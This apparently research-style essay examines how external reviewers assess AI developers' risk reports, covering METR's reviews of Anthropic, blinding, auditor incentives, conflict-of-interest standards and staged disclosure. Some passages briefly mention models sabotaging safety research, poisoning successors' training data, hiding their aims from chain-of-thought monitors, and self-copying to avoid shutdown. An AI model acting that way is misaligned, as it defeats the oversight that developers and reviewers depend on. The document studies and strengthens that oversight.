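
### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Real reviews mix these questions together. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might sabotage safety research or poison the data used to train its successors. Anthropic asked METR to review the report.

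For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

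In at least one answer, Anthropic at first wrongly indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure could teach a model to leave its real aims out of the reasoning that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, so it revised parts of the report.

METR's published review lists 12 remaining issues, of which it classes ten as problems with the reasoning and two as missing information. A reviewer could have found most of the ten in a file that hid the company's name. For instance, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unlikely to manage complex plans partly because attackers could trick it with planted instructions. METR thought this was barely any evidence about the model's ability to do complex tasks, an objection that would apply to any company's model.

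Other judgments depended on facts about Anthropic. METR could not tell how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data, because that probably depended on Anthropic's precautions. It agreed that the report's conclusion also covered a newer model, Opus 4.1, based on redacted details about how the two models differed. Without such details, METR could still have made most of its criticisms, because a reviewer can find flaws in an argument just by reading it. But it would have lacked grounds for some of its agreement, since accepting a conclusion also requires believing the premises.

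METR reviewed two more Anthropic reports in 2026. The first was about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version did not greatly influence METR's conclusions. METR's questions about more than two dozen points were more useful, because some of the answers led it to drop or downgrade its objections.

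METR also used information from outside the report. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But the system card, a separate public document about the model, showed that three had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that they might have felt pressured. A blind reviewer would have missed this unless the intermediary had included that part of the system card.

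In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. A blind reviewer with only that report would probably have disagreed. If METR is right, that reviewer would have been wrong about the model but would have usefully shown that the report didn't prove its case.

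These reviews depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company could have vetoed publication of the review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, although its checks only led METR to reword one minor issue. Anthropic also doesn't always get an outside review. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request one for the August 2026 risk report but had not done so when thezvi (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

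### A review from the published text

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that was closer to a blind one. The reviewers knew who the developer was, but they had little contact with it and relied on a paper it had published. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because this would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of the model's own situation, and the model did not have what was needed. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

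One serious weakness in the argument is that severe harm can happen without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had been trying to hide anything. Finding this weakness required no inside information, so a reviewer who didn't know which company wrote the argument could have made the same objection.

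The reviewers could not work out what Google DeepMind meant by "internal deployment". It might have meant use within the laboratory, or use across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. Knowing the developer's name helped them see why the difference mattered, but they still had to rely on their own assumptions. A blind reviewer with an exact description of who used the model, and for what, would have been better informed on this point.

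Barrett and colleagues also argue that tests can't justify deploying a model that could cause severe harm. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, regulators and engineers also expect evidence about how the organisation works. The published safety case contained little of this evidence, so the reviewers would have been missing the same information whether or not they knew the developer's name.

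### Grading the companies themselves

Sometimes reviewers are judging the company itself. For its index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine AI companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. It published the experts' names but kept their individual grades confidential. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

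The institute could replace each company's name with a random letter. This might reduce the halo effect, in which a good opinion of a company in one area raises its grades in others. Anthropic led in five of the six areas, perhaps because it was more careful in all of them, or perhaps partly because the experts expected it to be. The published grades aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. If a second panel graded the same evidence with letters in place of names and Anthropic's lead shrank, that would suggest a halo effect.

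Replacing company names with letters would work best for indicators that an assistant can turn into short, standard entries, such as a benchmark score, the use of watermarks or the contents of a whistleblowing policy. The institute could give a company a new letter for each indicator, so that an expert who recognised it in one would not automatically recognise it in the others. But the experts currently decide how much weight each indicator deserves within an area. If the letters changed, they could not combine a company's results, so the institute would have to fix the weights in advance.

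Replacing company names with letters would do little to hide the companies' identities in the indicators on military work, major incidents and lobbying, because anyone who follows the news would recognise them. For example, the index's evidence includes Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, which led the company to lose a contract. Removing such episodes would keep Anthropic's reputation from influencing the experts, but it would also hide some of the conduct they are supposed to grade.

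Even with letters in place of names, a careful company that discloses little could still look much like a careless one, because the index relies mainly on public information and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The institute tries to make the comparison fairer by explaining Chinese regulation in its grading sheets, so that its experts don't judge Chinese companies by assumptions drawn from the United States and Europe, where companies rely more on voluntary public policies.

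### When hiding a name removes helpful context

A French experiment shows that blinding can hurt the people it is meant to help. In 2009, the government began a trial of anonymous résumés to reduce discrimination in hiring. J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anonymes, en France* reports that 62% of the firms invited agreed to take part. The public employment service chose suitable candidates for each job and randomly sent firms either normal résumés or versions without the candidate's name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age or family situation.

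The researchers followed 1,268 candidates. With normal résumés, minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview. With anonymous résumés, that gap grew to about 13 points, and the gap in hiring grew by 3.7 points. The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work* reports the early results as odds. Candidates of foreign origin or from deprived areas had a one in ten chance of an interview with normal résumés and a one in 22 chance with anonymous ones. Everyone else's chances rose from one in eight to one in six.

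*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) offers two explanations. Firms chose whether to take part, and those that agreed had treated minority candidates better than those that refused. The participating firms also seem to have given less weight to a gap in employment when they knew that the candidate came from a disadvantaged group. The anonymous résumé still showed the gap but hid the reason to overlook it.

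A blind reviewer might mark down a Chinese AI company for not publishing a safety policy, whereas a reviewer who knew where the company was based could consider what Chinese law requires instead. Blinding could also do harm if only fair-minded reviewers agree to it, because it would take away context they use well and have no effect on the prejudiced reviewers.

The trial doesn't show that anonymous résumés made hiring decisions less accurate, because the researchers measured who got interviews and jobs, not who would have done the work best. Making allowances for a disadvantaged developer could also be a mistake in a risk review. A small company may have poor security because it can't afford better, but that doesn't make its model's weights any harder to steal.

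### Passing on the facts without the name

An intermediary could withhold the developer's name and still give reviewers the information that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list as helpful to evaluators in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. This includes details of the training data, the settings used in deployment, the developer's own test results and its safeguards. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its Claude Code use instead of 10%. A reviewer would learn more about the risk from that 10% figure than from Anthropic's name alone.

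The same approach could work for a company's past conduct. The intermediary might write, without naming the company, that the company kept eight of its ten public safety commitments and dropped the other two after a competitor released a stronger model. This would help a reviewer estimate whether the company will keep its next promise, without reminding the reviewer of everything else they have heard about it.

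The facts that best distinguish one company from another also help to identify it. Suppose a reviewer knows that a system comes from one of the nine companies in the index. If the file mentions a weakened pledge to pause, the reviewer can use the index's findings to narrow the list to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. If it also mentions the lost Pentagon contract, only Anthropic remains. The intermediary could instead write "the developer has refused some military work", but the reviewer would then know less about how firmly the company had acted. Technical facts are often safer to pass on, because many companies could have the same monitoring rate or security design.

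Someone who knows the developer's name also has to summarize its record for the reviewer. Deciding whether a company "kept" a vague commitment takes judgment, and an intermediary who admires the company may count a partial success as a full one. The reviewer would then receive a number that looks neutral but reflects the intermediary's bias. Having two people assess the record separately, from documents with the name removed where possible, would reduce this bias but not eliminate it.

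A blind reviewer also has fewer ways to check what the company says. An intermediary could have passed on METR's question about the pressure on Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic might still have corrected its answer. But METR also compared the company's answers with an employee's account and looked up the survey results in another document. A blind reviewer would have to realise that there was something to check and then ask the intermediary to check it.

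## Safeguards that leave the names visible

METR needed to know about Anthropic to make some of its judgments. Blinding would have taken that knowledge away, which is a reason to examine how well methods that hide nothing reduce the same biases. Other fields pair experts who disagree, stop companies from choosing their own auditors, or make experts declare their ties and stand aside if the ties are too close.

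### Making opponents agree on a test

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman disliked the usual academic quarrel, in which one side publishes a critique, the other publishes a reply, and nobody concedes anything. He proposed adversarial collaboration instead, in which people who disagree work together after agreeing on what evidence would settle their dispute.

In 2001, Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig published a model of the procedure, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The two sides agree on the wording of the question and on a test, and each writes down the result it expects. The arbiter helps run the test, and everyone signs one report, which can include separate passages on what they still dispute. The paper advises both sides to assume that the first study will be inconclusive, and to let each side propose another after seeing the data. This advice was realistic, because Kahneman and Hertwig still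 interpreted their results differently at the end.

A later dispute over income and happiness went better. Kahneman and Angus Deaton had found that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000, and Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. In 2023, Killingsworth and Kahneman, again with Mellers, reported that happiness levels off for about the unhappiest fifth of people and keeps rising with income for most others.

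In an AI review, the opponents could be one expert who tends to trust the developer and one who doesn't. Before OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to find the worst case, two such experts could have agreed on how thorough the retraining had to be and what score on a biology test would count as dangerous. The trusting expert would then have found it harder to explain away a high score, and the other would have found it harder to dismiss a low one. This addresses deference and reputational bias, but it does little about an expert who wants the developer's next contract. A developer that chose both experts could also choose a weak critic.

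The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried the method on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the institute's project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. The concerned participants were all specialists in the subject. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record of prediction. The two groups discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

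At the end of the project, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the gap can't be due to a lack of information or exposure to other views, since the project had supplied plenty of both.

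One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the participants' answers implied that settling this would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

The formula used earlier for a company that may or may not keep its promises, $r = q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_0$, helps explain why cruxes can do so little to narrow disagreement. Here $q$ is the probability that the answer is yes, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the risk estimates after a yes and a no. In a made-up example, a concerned participant thinks yes and no equally likely, and would put the risk at 25% after a yes and 15% after a no, which averages 20%. A sceptic gives a yes a 10% chance, and would put the risk at 1% after a yes and 0.02% after a no, which averages about 0.12%. Either answer would change both estimates, but while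 a no would shrink the gap between them from about 20 points to 15, a yes would widen it to 24.

When asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of severe harms, the groups gave much closer estimates, with medians of 40% and 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the same point after a conversation with Ezra Karger, one of the researchers. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, presents the work as an exploration of the method's limits.

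Those limits may be less severe in a risk review. Reviewers often ask whether a particular attack works on a particular model, which is closer to the disputes Kahneman had in mind than a forecast for 2100 that no test due by 2030 can settle. Agreement would also be a poor measure of success, because two people can agree on a wrong answer. A list of which test results would matter, written before anyone knows them, may be more useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the need for such a list, since METR found that much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

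### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they hire and pay themselves. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, some auditors presumably did not take all the measurements they reported. Plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000.

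Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years and left the others under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
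- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured the same pollutants again for a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

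Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new rules cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The new rules also reduced pollution. Roughly six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less, on average, than plants under the old ones. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them.

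Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they too reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The same firm reported differently depending on who chose it, who paid it and who might check its work. This is much stronger evidence about self-interest than anything in the peer-review trials, and it comes from real audits that had consequences.

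The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because the plants got all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay alone would leave a plant free to offer a bribe. With re-checks alone, plants could still choose whom to hire, so an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Auditors who were randomly assigned but paid less than the cost of the work would have no reason to do it properly.

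Gujarat's auditors were also filing numbers that everyone involved considered unreliable. Nobody has shown anything comparable among the organisations that evaluate leading AI models, so an 80% improvement is not a sensible forecast for AI. But evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill have the same kind of incentive as those auditors, even if it leads them to soften their wording rather than invent measurements.

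### What AI auditing would need to copy Gujarat

| In the Gujarat trial | In AI review in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Plants had to use the auditor assigned to them | Developers mostly choose their own evaluators |
| Between 34 and 42 audit firms were active each year | Few organisations have the necessary expertise |
| A central pool paid a flat fee | Developers pay some evaluators, and donors fund others |
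| Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the readings | The Accord and Anthropic's scheme, as announced, include no random re-checks |
| The regulator could fine a plant or close it | The White House pledges are voluntary |

The closest proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), would have the US government create a body to accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits, funded by an industry fee. One weakness is that the fee would be opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out, whereas Gujarat's plants had no choice about their auditor.

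Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pool money in a fund started by their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Pooling would make a harsh report on one company less likely to reduce the evaluator's income. It would not help an evaluator that all the companies found too strict, unless someone outside the industry decided how to spend the money.

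An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need fees from developers. METR is funded this way, but the companies it evaluates also give it access to their models and credit for using them. A developer can therefore make METR's work harder by withholding either. Compulsory assignment would address this better than any funding rule, because the developer would have to admit whichever evaluator the intermediary sent.

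Re-checks are practical for countable results. A second team could run the same attack on the same version of a model and compare success rates. If an evaluator had skewed five results and the second team repeated a random fifth of all the evaluator's results, the team would have about a 67% chance ($1-0.8^5$) of repeating at least one skewed result. An intermediary would have to store the tested version, since developers update their models often.

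A judgment about whether humans could lose control of an AI system is much harder to re-check. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring this, and worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Two honest teams could easily disagree, so paying evaluators to match the second team would reward them for guessing its answer. For these questions, a sponsor could copy the random assignment and the flat fee but should probably leave out the accuracy bonus.

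Audit requirements can also be too narrow to have much effect. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but changed little of what employers did. Gujarat's reform cut pollution because accurate reports went to a regulator who used them. An honest AI audit that nobody has to act on may improve public knowledge without making any system safer.

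### Disclosure and exclusion under AEF-1

AI evaluators have so far relied mostly on rules about declaring conflicts of interest. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Transluce's *Governance* says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, has published an account of how it complies. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters and reports which versions it received. It sometimes asks a developer to cover its costs, discloses whether it did, and never accepts money that depends on the result. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report early and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not poor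 results. If SecureBio removes something, it says whether the omission materially affects the conclusions.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026) applied similar ideas to evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its more than 100 initial signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and leaders of several organisations that do such work. The signatories ask that AI companies not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or tie rewards to their findings. They also ask companies to bring in several organisations and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.

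Besides disclosure, the letter calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. It also calls on companies to limit redactions to a fixed period and to a few purposes, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

Under these conditions, a developer can still redact a lot. In METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential material from speeding up rival developers, which could fall under the letter's exception for intellectual property. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say which of them relied on redacted evidence, but readers can't check whether that evidence supports them.

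Anthropic had more power over an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let the company veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers' conclusions did not change. The reviewers had agreed to those terms before Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced employee-like access for a METR team and set out the company's own test of independence. Under that test, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult to achieve when only the company can provide the access.

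### Criticism of the standard

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher, examined the Forum's twelve members in late November. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support many evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. People involved with the Forum responded by pointing to the AEF-1 standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), published on 3 December, Bak-Coleman replied that the standard has serious gaps.

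The clearest gap concerns past and future employment. AEF-1's checklist covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", but not people who left the company last month, recently finished consulting for it or have a job offer from it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

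More generally, AEF-1 also says that an evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A job offer is surely relevant, so the standard doesn't permit an evaluator to conceal one. But it relies on evaluators to notice and judge their own conflicts, which the allegiance studies suggest is unreliable. Bak-Coleman cites disclosures in METR's report that one person on its November assessment had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. In another case, a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR contributed to a report that covered OpenAI, but Bak-Coleman found no mention of the earlier job in the report's checklist.

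Another gap is that a competitor could control the evaluator. AEF-1's requirement that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" would not prevent this. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations use a stricter rule for their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

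Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with future access. An evaluator may soften a report in the hope of being invited to the next review, with no payment or job offer to declare. The objection is sound, but it applies to disclosure rules in general. Nearly every evaluator wants to be invited back, so readers couldn't tell from a declaration of that wish who had softened a report. The Forum's letter addresses the problem more directly with a request for protection from retaliation, though a company could give another reason for choosing a different evaluator next time.

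The remaining objection is about donors. The rule on control applies only to the company under review, so it doesn't cover a philanthropist who owns shares in that company and funds the evaluator. The general duty to disclose could cover them, if the evaluator considered the donor's shares relevant. This tie seems weaker than a direct fee, because it would influence the evaluator only if the donor would punish an unwelcome finding or the evaluator feared that they would. Donors' influence could also make a report more alarming, since many donors to AI safety organisations worry a lot about AI and might prefer such a report. Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and says that the problem is the structure, not anyone's intentions.

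Bak-Coleman doesn't identify a case where any of these ties changed a finding, but he argues that readers can't rule it out. He quotes METR's own policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. That test is better than a checklist, but somebody other than METR should probably apply it.

### When disclosure helps

Closing every gap in AEF-1 would make disclosures more complete, but experiments suggest that disclosure can make advice worse. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When nobody disclosed this, these advisers suggested about $20 on average, and the people they advised estimated about $17. With disclosure, the advisers suggested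 about $24, and the estimates rose to about $18.

People discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, by about $6 instead of $3, but the advisers had raised their suggestions by more than the extra discount. They may have been compensating for the scepticism they expected, or felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate. Either motive is possible in an AI evaluator who has listed every tie to the developer, though an evaluator, unlike the students advising about jars of coins, has a professional reputation to protect.

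Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving it. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing might look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. An intermediary could therefore report a reviewer's ties to the sponsor, so the sponsor's staff wouldn't have to question the reviewer's honesty face to face.

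The most encouraging evidence for disclosure concerns conflicts that people can avoid. In experiments published in 2014, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with their clients' interests. Advisers who would have to disclose the incentive were more likely to turn it down, and they gave better advice as a result. An evaluator can sell its shares, decline a developer's free credits or postpone job talks until the report is out, so requiring disclosure of these conflicts might help even before anyone reads the disclosure. It can't work that way for access, because every evaluator needs it.

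Even careful readers have trouble using a disclosure, because they can't tell from it how large the bias is. American internists marked down company-funded drug trials heavily, while Dutch psychiatrists hardly marked them down at all. Exclusion rules avoid this problem by keeping people with conflicts of interest out of the decision, but in a field with so few experts they can also remove the people who know most. The heart associations let such people speak but not vote, a compromise that seems well suited to AI.

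### Combining these safeguards with blinding

Blinding changes what a reviewer knows, while the other safeguards change what the reviewer stands to gain or has to answer for afterwards. The error model shows why the choice between them depends on the bias. The table uses the earlier example of a reviewer whose expectation is 0.4 points too low and who shades the report down by 0.3 points, with $T=S=N=1$. It gives the error under each safeguard, assuming the safeguard works perfectly.

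| Safeguard | What it removes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.75 |
| Hiding the name | Both distortions, but also the information in the name | 0.667 |
| Independent selection and pay | The shading | 0.54 |
| Predictions agreed with an opponent | The wrong expectation | 0.59 |

In this case, leaving the name visible and changing who pays the reviewer works best. If the reviewer's expectation were wrong by 1.2 points, blinding would work better, reducing the error to 0.667, compared with 0.86 for independent pay. Even a blind review would need independent pay if the reviewer wanted to please the sponsor regardless of who built the system.

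Hiding the developer's name complicates the rules on conflicts of interest. A reviewer who doesn't know whose system it is can't declare shares in the company or step aside. The intermediary would have to ask every reviewer beforehand about ties to all the likely developers, since asking about only one would give away the name. It would also have to screen people out without saying why.

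## A staged procedure, and the trial that would test it

In staged disclosure, an idea from forensic science, reviewers judge the system without knowing who built it and record that judgment, then learn the developer's name and judge the system again. This gives the sponsor an estimate that the name had less chance to influence, while still letting reviewers use what they know about the company.

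### How forensic examiners unmask evidence in stages

After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, senior FBI examiners said they were "100%" certain that a fingerprint connected with the attack belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, but they were wrong. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) explain in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* that the examiners had compared the print side by side with Mayfield's before analysing it on its own. A US government inquiry concluded that this had probably encouraged circular reasoning, in which examiners read details of Mayfield's print into the unclear one. The colleagues who verified the match already knew the first examiner's conclusion.

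Dan Krane and colleagues proposed a safeguard for DNA analysis in a 2008 letter, *Sequential Unmasking*. The examiner documents their analysis of the crime scene evidence before seeing the suspect's sample. They can revise that analysis freely afterwards, as long as the changes are recorded.

Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because recording a change makes possible bias visible but doesn't prevent it. In their version, linear sequential unmasking, examiners also state how confident they are in the first analysis, and the laboratory limits later changes. It might cap the number of changes, or let examiners add details but not delete any. It could also let them revise tentative findings but have a second, blind examiner review any change to a confident one. Dror (2025) writes in *Biased and Biasing* that the FBI's laboratory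 emphasized a linear approach more partly because of the Mayfield case.

In 2021, Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method from comparisons of samples to expert decisions in general. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the extended version into a worksheet, which a case manager can fill in before the examiner sees anything. The case manager scores each piece of information from 1 to 5 on its biasing power (how strongly it pushes towards a conclusion), how open it is to interpretation and how irrelevant it is to the task. Examiners get low-scoring information first and high-scoring information late or never. Information about which side hired the expert, for example, scores 4 for biasing power and 5 for irrelevance.

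Experts don't always agree on the best order for examining evidence. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of abuse. About 37% would read the transcript of the child's interview, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Another 31% would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some thought the recording was the least biased evidence, while others worried that the child's emotions would sway them. In an AI review, the intermediary should therefore fix the order beforehand so that nobody can choose it to suit the result.

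Withholding the wrong information can also do harm. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor*, discuss the pathologist who, to avoid bias, examined George Floyd's body without first watching the video of the police restraining him. They argue that a pathologist needs to know the circumstances of a death in custody to work out its cause. An intermediary would make a similar mistake by hiding how many people will use an AI system or what tools it can control.

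### Whether staging makes judgments more accurate

The most direct test so far, Oberlader and Verschuere's *Bias is persistent* (2025), had discouraging results. In it, 308 people, most of them with no experience of risk assessment, judged a fictional man convicted of raping a colleague. They answered four questions from a standard risk scale, then learned that the correct result was a below-average risk, with a 12% chance of another violent offence within five years. They then said whether their own assessment would match that result. Some participants also read details that the scale doesn't use, such as the man's lack of empathy for the victim.

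| When participants read the irrelevant details | Share who departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before using the scale | 76% |
| After using the scale | 72% |

Nearly all the departures were upward. Reading the details at the start had a moderate effect (a standardised difference of 0.40). Delaying them made almost no difference, and only withholding them completely helped.

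One important difference between the experiment and staged disclosure is that participants saw the scale's result but never recorded a risk estimate of their own before reading the irrelevant details. Still, the experiment suggests that reviewers' final estimates could be about as biased as if they had known the developer's name from the start. In that case, the main benefit of staging would be having the blind estimate on record. Oberlader and Verschuere think sequencing might work better with rules for when, and how far, to depart from the scale.

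People who commit to an answer first can have the opposite problem and hold to it too firmly. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with advice from an AI tool. Some saw the advice immediately, and others only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first rarely changed their minds and agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists overall, but seeing its advice immediately improved their accuracy only slightly, because they also followed its mistakes.

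After a blind judgment, then, a reviewer might give an admired name too much weight or give important new evidence too little.

### An invented review from start to finish

Suppose Alder, an invented company with a reputation for caution, wants to release a model that is good at finding security flaws. The intermediary asks five reviewers to estimate the probability that, within a year of release, someone will use the model in a cyberattack that causes at least $100 million in damage.

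The intermediary spends five days preparing the file, which includes transcripts, test results, the expected number of users, a description of the safeguards and the company's promise that staff will check every suspicious account each day. The intermediary removes Alder's name and any terms that would identify the company, then uses the worksheet to decide the order in which reviewers will see the remaining information. Logs of the staff's checks come first because they are relevant and fairly objective, followed by a summary of how well the company has kept similar promises, and then the name.

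The reviewers have two weeks to study the file and send questions to the model through the intermediary. Working alone, they put the probability at 1%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 15%, so the median is 4%. Each also gives a range. For the reviewer who said 4%, the range is 1% to 7%, because she thinks the risk is 1% if staff really do the checks and 7% if they don't. She has no way of knowing which is true, so she gives each a 50% chance:

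$$0.5\times1\% + 0.5\times7\% = 4\%.$$

She also writes down that she expects to lower her estimate to about 2% if the logs show that staff do the checks on at least 80% of days.

Once the estimates are in, the reviewers guess who the developer is. Two name Alder, one names a rival and two have no idea, so the median estimate is only partly blind. The intermediary waits for all five reviewers to finish before revealing anything, because someone who finished early could tell the others. One of the software conferences that Le Goues and colleagues studied instead showed reviewers the authors' names as soon as they submitted their first reviews.

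The reviewers then see the logs for 30 days that the intermediary chose at random. Staff did the checks on 25 of them, or about 83%. The reviewer's new estimate is

$$0.83\times1\% + 0.17\times7\% \approx 2\%.$$

She doesn't revise her estimate again when she sees the company's record and name. She gives the logs as her reason for the earlier revision, and the panel's median also falls to 2%. The intermediary publishes both medians, with the individual estimates and ranges, the guesses, and the reasons for each revision. Readers who don't trust Alder's logs can still use the 4% median.

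### Telling a reasoned revision from deference

The same fall from 4% to 2% could also come from deference. The medians at each stage help to show which is more likely.

| Median after each stage | Reasoned revision | Probable deference |
|---|---|---|
| Blind file | 4% | 4% |
| Logs of the staff's checks | 2% | 4% |
| Summary of the company's record | 2% | 3.5% |
| Developer's name | 2% | 2% |

In the last column, most of the fall comes after the reviewers learn the name, when they have already seen the main facts that would justify trusting the company. This doesn't prove deference, because the name may remind a reviewer of a relevant fact that the intermediary left out. In that case, the reviewer should state the fact so that the intermediary can check it and share it with the others.

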